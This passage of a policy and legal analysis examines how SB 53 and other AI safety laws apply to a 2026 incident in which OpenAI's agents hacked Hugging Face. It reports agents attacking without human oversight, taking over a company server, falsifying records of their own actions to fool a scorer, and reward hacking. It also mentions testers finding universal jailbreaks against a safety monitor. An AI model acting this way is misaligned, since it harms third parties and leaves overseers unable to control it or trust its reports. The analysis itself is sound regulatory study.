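At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported the remark. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them are easy to compare with the facts of the hack.

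| What the Act covers | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | The agents took credentials, data and code. There was no known death or injury. |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, and the Act lists both. But the known harm was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. |
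| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody is known to have been hurt. |
| Deception of the developer by a model to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable. |

The fourth kind is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, so it is the most likely to cover a near miss. Its first element, deception, was present. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though every case they spotted was a small trial of the technique.

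The deception must also be directed against the developer, to subvert its controls or monitoring. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues read, the agents that discussed falsifying records always wanted to fool the automated scorer, never a human. The agents wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts. OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test is different from evading oversight. The state could answer that OpenAI used the scorer to help check the agents' work, and that the false entries would have misled a human reader just as well.

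The Act's exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply. It covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. Mission Local describes the exception more broadly, saying that the reporting rules cover incidents outside an evaluation.

The last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the vaguest. Hundreds of agents attacking a company together, against their instructions, look like evidence of it. OpenAI could reply that a break-in with limited damage is weak evidence about the chance of one that causes a billion dollars in damage.

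The state's conclusion is therefore sound for the first three kinds and debatable for the fourth. Snow also spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of falsified records. The emergency services office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to force AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents. That is a fair description of the statute, which leaves the state relying on companies to volunteer news of serious near misses. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for better information-sharing requirements.

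OpenAI disclosed this incident promptly once it had made the connection. But Reuters later linked the company to a previously undisclosed episode in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover that episode either, nor the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed over the summer. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

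The EU's Code of Practice would have been a better fit, since it lists serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not anyone is hurt. But a company could still argue that it wasn't covered, because the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market and the prototype that did most of the damage was never on any market.

### Outside audits and investigations

An auditor can look for breaches that the company has not noticed or would rather not report. SB 53 doesn't require an audit. A large developer must describe in its safety framework its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must state in each transparency report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

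California passed two further laws on auditing in 2026. SB 813 requires the state to certify independent bodies that can test frontier models, with a deadline of January 2028 according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 gives them a modest incentive, because a court may treat the audit as relevant, but not conclusive, if someone later sues the developer over harm. Signatories of the EU Code go further by agreeing to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

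The investigation by Wijk and colleagues shows what outsiders can do when a company gives them access. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI without payment and agreed with the company on seven questions to investigate. These were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

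OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The investigators agreed not to examine:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how far the security breach extended;
- how well OpenAI investigated the incident and planned to prevent another;
- how training had produced the behaviour, and whether it was part of a wider pattern;
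- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The dates excluded the warning signs in May. The decisions of June 27 and July 5 fell within the dates, but the list of topics excluded them. An enforcer would want to know about those decisions because they show whether OpenAI's staff followed the company's procedures. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had barely addressed OpenAI's organisational failures.

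On their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received an overlapping set of 1,196. To check whether anything important was missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Any auditor who has to rely on records supplied by a company could use the same method if there are two sets of records that the company would find hard to alter consistently.

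Other weaknesses were harder to fix. The investigators could not run the prototype, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own researchers. The three of them had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators state that, apart from redactions noted in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

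According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a fuller inquiry would need to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, access complete transcripts or test environments, and interview staff. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first investigation to establish the basic facts quickly.

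METR also tested a company's safety claim before any disaster had happened. Anthropic claimed in a Risk Report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

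Examples in material that Anthropic had left out of the published report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the most useful finding for an enforcer, because a regulator who read only the published report would have formed too favourable a view. METR's doubts about detection point to a more basic limit of auditing. An auditor can show that a company's evidence is weak and still be unable to say whether the model is dangerous. A law that penalised only false conclusions would miss such a case, but a requirement for adequate evidence might catch it.

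### What employees may disclose

Employees can give an enforcer information that auditors have agreed not to ask for. SB 53 protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from giving information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate the problem, and it may not retaliate against them for doing so.

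To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act. Departing from a published safety framework violates the Act, so a covered employee who reports that the company skipped a test its framework requires is protected even if the test would have found nothing. San Francisco Public Press reports that, apart from predictions of catastrophe, the law leaves employees unprotected until harm has occurred, but the Act also covers reports of violations that have not caused harm.

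The bigger restriction is on who qualifies for whistleblower protection. Early drafts of the bill covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, but the legislature removed them in September 2025. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the Public Press. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which sponsored the bill, told the paper that developers worried about insiders revealing proprietary information, and defended the final wording as a balance. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still protects employees outside safety roles when they report violations to a government agency or a manager.

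Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it on what the company is doing about their complaint, and report to directors and officers at least quarterly. If the staff's May 26 observations had reached OpenAI's leaders through such a channel, they would have had six weeks to act before the attack.

New York relies on its existing whistleblower law, which protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It doesn't limit protection to safety staff. The EU's general whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act and covers contractors and former employees as well.

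A dispute at OpenAI shows how much the list of permitted recipients matters. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI says an investigation found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three reject this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three researchers also said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

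All three could probably argue that they were covered employees, depending on their exact duties. But METR is not the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, so SB 53's clause would not protect what Korbak told METR, however serious the subject. The general whistleblower law doesn't list outside evaluators either. Any of the three would have a better claim if they had also reported a danger or violation to a manager or a government authority and that report had contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. That is a heavy burden, but proof of a real breach of confidentiality rules might meet it.

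Whoever is right about these dismissals, SB 53 doesn't protect employees who speak frankly to outside evaluators without clear permission, even though evaluators depend on employees being frank with them.

### A regulator's power to demand evidence

California's Office of Emergency Services reviews what companies send it, but SB 53 doesn't give the state the right to inspect a developer's offices or test its models. The attorney general can go further by using general powers of investigation. In September 2026, the attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). The state sued the company in November.

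Investigators can use a subpoena to get internal messages and test results that no public report contains. SB 53 makes subpoenas more useful by requiring a company that redacts a document published under the Act to keep the full version for five years, so investigators can later compare the two. But investigators normally issue a subpoena because they already suspect a violation, and in this case the suspicion came from events that Hugging Face and OpenAI had made public themselves. A subpoena also gives investigators records rather than a working model that the state's experts could test.

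Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a provider and, if those are not enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access, including to the source code if necessary, and faces a fine for refusing. To use these powers well, the Commission will need staff who can test models that the models' own developers struggle to assess.

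### Proposed repairs and their costs

In August, OpenAI proposed extending SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI would define as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

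The new definition would do more good than the extension to earlier stages. Under SB 53, incident reports must already state whether internal use was involved, so the duty to report isn't limited to public models. The Hugging Face incident fell outside that duty mostly because of the level of harm required. OpenAI's wording would have covered it, because it includes conduct that could expose another organisation's secrets even if nobody is hurt. But the wording protects only third parties, so it might not have covered the takeover of OpenAI's own server, whose discovery by staff on July 5 was the clearest chance to prevent the attack.

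If developers had to report every attempt, the emergency services office would receive far more reports than it could read, and the serious cases would be harder to find. OpenAI's technical report describes reward hacking, in which a model games its test instead of doing the task, as a common problem in training and evaluations. A sensible rule might require a full report when a model gets out of its test environment or defeats a security control, as in the July 5 takeover, and a periodic count of lesser attempts.

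The state's own proposals go beyond OpenAI's. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to recommend changes to the law. Their report, published on November 18 and summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends baseline standards set by the state, wider incident reporting, and mandatory independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Mandatory audits would end the arrangement in which OpenAI chose the dates and ruled out topics, but only if the law, rather than the company's contract with the auditor, set what the auditor may examine.

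Audits are expensive. In six days, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied free. The sum is trivial for a large frontier developer but not for a non-profit or a small state agency. If the developer pays, it gains some influence over the auditor, so it would be safer to fund audits through a levy on all large developers and have the state assign the auditors.

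Developers also have reasonable grounds to protect trade secrets. OpenAI redacted details of how it had trained and used the prototype, and leaking them could help competitors or thieves. This is a good reason to keep audits confidential but a weaker reason to reject them, since OpenAI showed the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and still controlled what they published.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) support building on SB 53 rather than replacing it. They describe the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while the government checks their claims. They recommend that California strengthen the organisations able to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.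 They also ask how officials should sort incident reports, which will matter more if the law is broadened. Their caution about acting too early is reasonable, since a premature rule can lock in an ineffective policy. But the evidence from the summer suggests that California has so far relied much more on trusting companies than on checking their claims.

Finding independent checkers may be as hard as paying them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude many of the few people with the necessary skills, at least until the state has trained more.

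California could act on some of this soon. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027. But Moses notes that a California bill usually takes effect the following January, unless two-thirds of the legislature vote to treat it as urgent. On the usual timetable, a wider reporting duty would not begin until 2028.

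## Fining a company for breaking its commitments

An attorney general who has evidence that a developer broke its safety framework can ask a court for a civil penalty. In California, the case would rest on SB 53, which requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and "comply with" it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. If the law required only publication, the state could punish a company for having no framework but not for ignoring one. The duty to comply makes each clear promise legally binding on the company that made it, even on a subject that no legislator considered.

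As a result, two companies can do the same thing and only one of them breaks the law. If both release a model without an outside test for biological risk, the state can fine only the one whose framework promised that test.

### How a case would run

SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a penalty when a company fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false statement about safety, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its framework. New York's penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, lists the same four grounds.

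In a framework case the state would have to prove the following, normally on the civil standard of more likely than not:

1. The company was a large frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.
2. The promise was part of its framework on the day in question.
3. The company's conduct fell short of the promise.

It can be hard to establish which commitments applied to a company at the time of an alleged breach. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so until then the public may be reading a text that no longer applies. A company with several safety documents, such as OpenAI, may also dispute which of them is the legal framework.

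The state doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt. It also doesn't seem to need proof of intent, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements. A company that honestly misread its own framework would still have broken it, though a judge might think the breach less severe.

Severity is the only factor SB 53 requires the judge to consider when setting the fine. The Act doesn't mention the company's size, how long the breach lasted or how much the company gained from it. The penalty clause also leaves out smaller frontier developers, so the Act sets no fine if they fail to publish a transparency report or report an incident.

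Customers, competitors and watchdog groups cannot sue for these penalties in any of the three states. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California has no such express bar, and that its whistleblower provisions let covered employees sue over retaliation. A private plaintiff in California might try to sue over a breach of SB 53 under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful business practices. But the plaintiff must have lost money or property, and someone who merely learns that a company skipped a safety test usually hasn't. So in practice, one elected official decides whether to bring a framework case.

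The EU's procedure gives the European Commission more control, because Article 101 of the AI Act lets it fine providers of general-purpose models itself. A company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. It must also find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, which California's text doesn't require for a framework breach. It bases the amount on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

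### The maximum fines

| Law | Maximum fine | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
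| EU, AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2026 |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, then 30% | Never |

The American fines are a tenth of what legislators first proposed. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that SB 53's maximum began at $10 million. New York's legislature passed fines of $10 million and $30 million, which later amendments cut to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine writes in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) that Governor Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million.

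Illinois then copied New York's amounts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require a yearly independent audit, beginning in 2028. Illinois also requires large developers to file a statement about their ownership, offices and certain government contracts. According to the law firm Clark Hill, a state agency can charge a developer a penalty of $1,000 for each day it operates a frontier model in Illinois without a current statement.

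SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, would have based fines on the cost of a model's computing. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the maximums as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, which would be $100 million and $300 million for a model whose computing cost $1 billion. The bill reserved these fines for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a company would not have been fined for skipping a test if there were no consequences. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, thinks Newsom should have accepted it.

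A fine based on worldwide turnover reflects what a company gains from a breach better than one based on training cost, and turnover is easier to find in a company's accounts. Training cost has the advantage of rising as companies build larger models, but a model that was cheap to train can still earn a great deal. The EU caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

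### How large a fine has to be

A company that cares only about money will keep a commitment if breaking it costs more than it earns. Let *p* be the probability that the company pays a fine for a given breach, *F* the size of the fine and *G* the gain from the breach. The fine deters if

*p* × *F* > *G*, or equivalently *F* > *G* / *p*.

For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation equals about ten minutes' revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue.

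Suppose the company can gain $300 million by releasing a model before it has finished the safeguards its framework requires. That is a little over two days' revenue, a plausible gain from a head start over a competitor. If the authorities punish half of all such breaches, the fine has to exceed $300 million divided by 0.5, or $600 million, to make breaches unprofitable on average. At the same odds, California's $1 million fine has an expected cost of $500,000, one six-hundredth of the gain. Even if the authorities punished every breach, the company would pay only $1 million to gain $300 million.

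The EU's maximum fine passes this test comfortably. A fine of $1.5 billion deters the early release if the company thinks it has more than a 20% chance of paying it. Under SB 1047's formula, the fine for a first violation would have reached $600 million only if the computing used to train the model cost $6 billion. For a later violation, that computing would have had to cost $2 billion.

It is optimistic to assume that half of breaches would be punished. Someone has to discover the breach, the authority has to decide to act, and the case has to succeed. If each step has an 80% chance, all three will happen about 51% of the time. If only one breach in ten led to a fine, the fine would have to exceed $3 billion to deter a breach, which is twice the EU's maximum for this company. Better detection therefore deters breaches as much as a larger fine does, and it may be easier to get through a legislature.

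A court can also reduce the fine needed for deterrence by taking away the company's gain. If a company that loses its case must also give up the $300 million it gained, the fine needs to exceed only $300 million at the same 50% odds, instead of $600 million. A fine is still needed to offset the half of cases in which the company keeps its profit. SB 53's penalty clause doesn't provide for taking profits, but California is seeking the profits from OpenAI's alleged violations in a November lawsuit that relies on other laws, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

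The calculation leaves out other reasons companies have to comply. A lawsuit exposes internal messages, worries investors and takes up executives' time, and many managers would rather not break the law, however much the company would gain. The calculation also assumes that a company would receive the maximum fine, which overstates the EU's figure in particular.

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is better suited to the law's paperwork duties than to decisions about releasing a model. A company saves very little by failing to publish a transparency report, so even a modest chance of a $1 million fine should outweigh the saving.

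### What counts as one violation

SB 53 sets a maximum "per violation" without saying how to count violations. Suppose a company releases a model without four safeguards that its framework requires, and leaves it on the market for 90 days before adding them. A judge could count:

| Unit | Violations | Maximum in California | Maximum under New York's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision to release | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
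| Each missing safeguard | 4 | $4 million | $10 million |
| Each day on the market | 90 | $90 million | $268 million |

None of these reaches the $600 million in the earlier example, which would take 600 violations in California or about 200 in New York. New York's figures assume that the second safeguard or the second day counts as a "subsequent" violation. A company would argue that a violation is subsequent only if it follows an earlier penalty, and the penalty clause doesn't settle the question.

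California's law seems to fit the first or second method best, since it penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and doesn't mention days. A company could still face three penalties for different kinds of violation arising from one event if it skipped a required test, left the omission out of its transparency report and then told the public it had followed its framework.

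Under the Unfair Competition Law, the total penalty depends heavily on what a court counts as one violation. The maximum is $2,500 per violation, which the attorney general is seeking from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation by both defendants, each would owe at most $200,000. If it instead counted a misleading statement once for each of a million users who saw it, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

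California courts have accepted very large counts of violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties under this law and the state's false advertising law. The trial judge had counted individual marketing communications as violations and set the penalty at $1,250 for each. So a law with a $2,500 limit can expose a company to larger penalties than one with a $1 million limit, at least where the breach consists of statements to many people rather than a single event inside the company, such as a skipped test.

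Letting the judge decide how to count violations gives the state some bargaining power, because a company can't be sure how high the total fine will go. It also makes years of litigation more likely, and the US Constitution's ban on excessive fines limits the most aggressive ways of counting. Legislators who want a predictable penalty could set a sum per model per day, as Illinois did on a small scale for missing disclosure statements.

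### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in the law's second month. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its safety report for a model that writes software. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High ability in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests.

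Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating in cybersecurity triggers several protections. One guards against the model behaving deceptively or sabotaging research while the company uses it heavily in its own operations. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without this protection. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's reply on February 10 in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

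OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It relied on a note in its safety report, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity required the extra safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when a model had that capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

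Nathan Calvin of Encode AI answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI seemed to be trying to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor changed it before the release. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. The group also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

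OpenAI's safety report contains evidence for both sides. In OpenAI's favour, the company disclosed its interpretation of its framework, and its monitoring suggested that the model was unlikely to act against its instructions. But OpenAI wrote that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also described results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had watched the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring, which reviewed the model's actions only after they happened, would not have been adequate if the framework had required a full report on safeguards for internal use. If OpenAI's interpretation was wrong, it would have had difficulty showing that it had complied anyway.

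A court would have had to choose between the words OpenAI published and the meaning it intended. Judges must interpret SB 53 liberally to serve its purposes, which helps the state. Courts are reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule, but that reluctance carries less weight here than usual because OpenAI wrote the rule it was accused of breaking. OpenAI's concession about how the text could be read is probably the best evidence for the Midas Project's case.

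Nolan wrote that penalties could run into millions of dollars, depending on a violation's severity and duration. If only one violation were counted, the maximum would have been $1 million. A second violation might have been in the report's introduction, where OpenAI described the High rating as "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* also highlights this phrase.

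The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling or penalty has followed. The Hugging Face attack revived the dispute in July. In a follow-up for Fortune on July 25, Nolan (2026) quotes Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston, who argues that models able to attack a company for days clearly had long-range autonomy. Those were later models, so the attack doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy in February, but it would make it hard for OpenAI to use the same excuse again.

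Johnston and others also argued that the July models had reached OpenAI's Critical level, at which the framework required the company to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not directly address this argument at the time. Johnston acknowledged that this wording was also open to dispute. The Critical threshold refers to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were serious enough.

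The California Attorney General's Office made a similar accusation in its November lawsuit. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". But the title page names the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law as the basis of the suit, not SB 53. One likely reason is that those laws let the state ask for court orders and the surrender of profits, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a fine.

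### Whether fines reward weak promises

If the state punishes companies only for breaking their own promises, companies are safest promising little. Johnston described SB 53 as setting a very low floor, since a company adopts a voluntary plan of its choice, changes it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it. The Midas Project complains more broadly that AI companies write the standards they are graded on.

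The GPT-5.3-Codex report shows how a vague promise, like OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, protects a company. Before the release, outside testers spent 1,375 hours using earlier models to try to get past the automated monitor that blocks dangerous hacking requests. They found six universal jailbreaks, which are methods that consistently defeat a safeguard across many requests. OpenAI judged that these should not block the release, given its other layers of protection, and said it would fix them. That judgement may well have been right, but the same facts would have put OpenAI in breach if it had promised not to release a model while testers could still find a universal jailbreak.

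Raising the fine would give companies a stronger incentive to make vague commitments. With a maximum fine of $1 million, a company has little to gain by weakening its framework. If a breach could cost $600 million, its lawyers would scrutinize every specific number and deadline. A legislature that raises the fine without also controlling what companies promise could end up with frameworks that commit them to less.

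SB 53 controls this only loosely. A framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. A company that left out thresholds would not comply and could be fined. But the Act only requires the company to describe its approach to each topic, and sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. The state could set such minimums, as the governor's experts recommended in November. A fixed minimum is easy to enforce but may become outdated within months, so an agency would probably have to keep revising it. New York's law lets the state's new oversight office make rules, so that office could do some of this work (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

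SB 1047 would instead have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their own policies said. Under that standard, a court could compare a company's safeguards with those of careful competitors, and a weak framework would count against the company. In SB 53's introduction, the legislature states that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", but the sections that create legal duties don't require it. The drawback of a reasonable care standard is uncertainty, because experts disagree about what adequate care means for models that nobody has built before, and a judge would have to decide in hindsight.

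The EU combines a general duty with more detailed guidance. The AI Act requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so they can't escape that duty by writing a modest framework or refusing to sign the Code of Practice. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. This combination is the best available answer to the objection, though much still depends on how strictly the Commission interprets words such as "acceptable" when companies assess their own risks.

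Illinois's audits are a less complete answer. They will make it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but if the framework is weak, an auditor can still truthfully report that the company complied with it.

Enforcing even weak promises also has some value. Before 2026 a company could publish an impressive framework and ignore it without legal consequences. Now it must keep its promises, break the law, or publicly weaken the framework and justify the change in writing. If it weakens the framework, legislators and customers can at least see what it is no longer willing to promise.

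### Fines so far and the federal threat to state laws

Nobody appears to have paid a fine under any of these laws by early December 2026. New York and Illinois could not have imposed one, because their laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the Illinois duties begin only in 2028. The Commission has had its power to fine for four months, which is short for an EU investigation, and California has had its power for eleven. California's attorney general announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and said the office was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance more broadly (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The penalties requested in the November lawsuit have not been awarded.

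The absence of fines is weak evidence about how well companies are complying. There would be no fines if companies were keeping their promises, but the same would be true if the state couldn't see the breaches or didn't think a $1 million case was worth bringing. Deterrence, however, depends on how likely companies think they are to be fined, and so far they have seen no company pay a fine.

The federal government could also remove the state penalties. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to congressional leaders opposing the ban, and it failed that July, according to the California Attorney General's Office. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order authorising federal lawsuits against states whose AI laws the administration sees as hindering innovation. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act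 soon afterwards, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or persuade Congress to override it. In July 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring still described the laws of California, New York and Illinois as "essentially a national framework", even without federal action (*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). California's leaders have since been planning to strengthen SB 53, which suggests they expect it to survive.

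By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that federal law overrides it, which would be true even without that clause. It also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If the Pentagon, for example, bought a model under terms that ruled out a safeguard promised in the company's framework, the company could use the contract as a defence against a fine.

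## Holding a company liable for false safety statements

A company can comply fully with a weak safety framework and still tell the public that its models are safer than they are. False-statement liability covers that case. An enforcer compares what the company said with what it knew or did, so having a weak framework is no defense. The enforcer has to show that the company misdescribed its own tests, safeguards or results, but doesn't have to settle how safe a frontier model should be, which experts dispute.

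### What an enforcer has to prove

The laws differ in detail but draw on the same five elements:

1. The company made a statement, whether in a safety report, an advertisement, an interview or an answer to a regulator.
2. The statement was false, or it misled people by leaving something out.
3. It was material, meaning important enough to affect the decision of the person or authority relying on it.
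4. The company had the state of mind that the law requires. Some laws require an intention to deceive, and others require nothing.
5. Someone relied on the statement or lost money because of it. Private plaintiffs usually have to prove this, but governments usually don't.

A statement can mislead even if every word of it is true. For example, a company might write that outside experts tested a new model for biological risk. That would reassure readers too much if the experts had only one afternoon of access or tested an earlier, weaker version. Saying nothing is usually safer for the company than telling a half-truth, which can breach the main US anti-fraud rule for securities. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not breach that rule, even if another rule required the company to speak.

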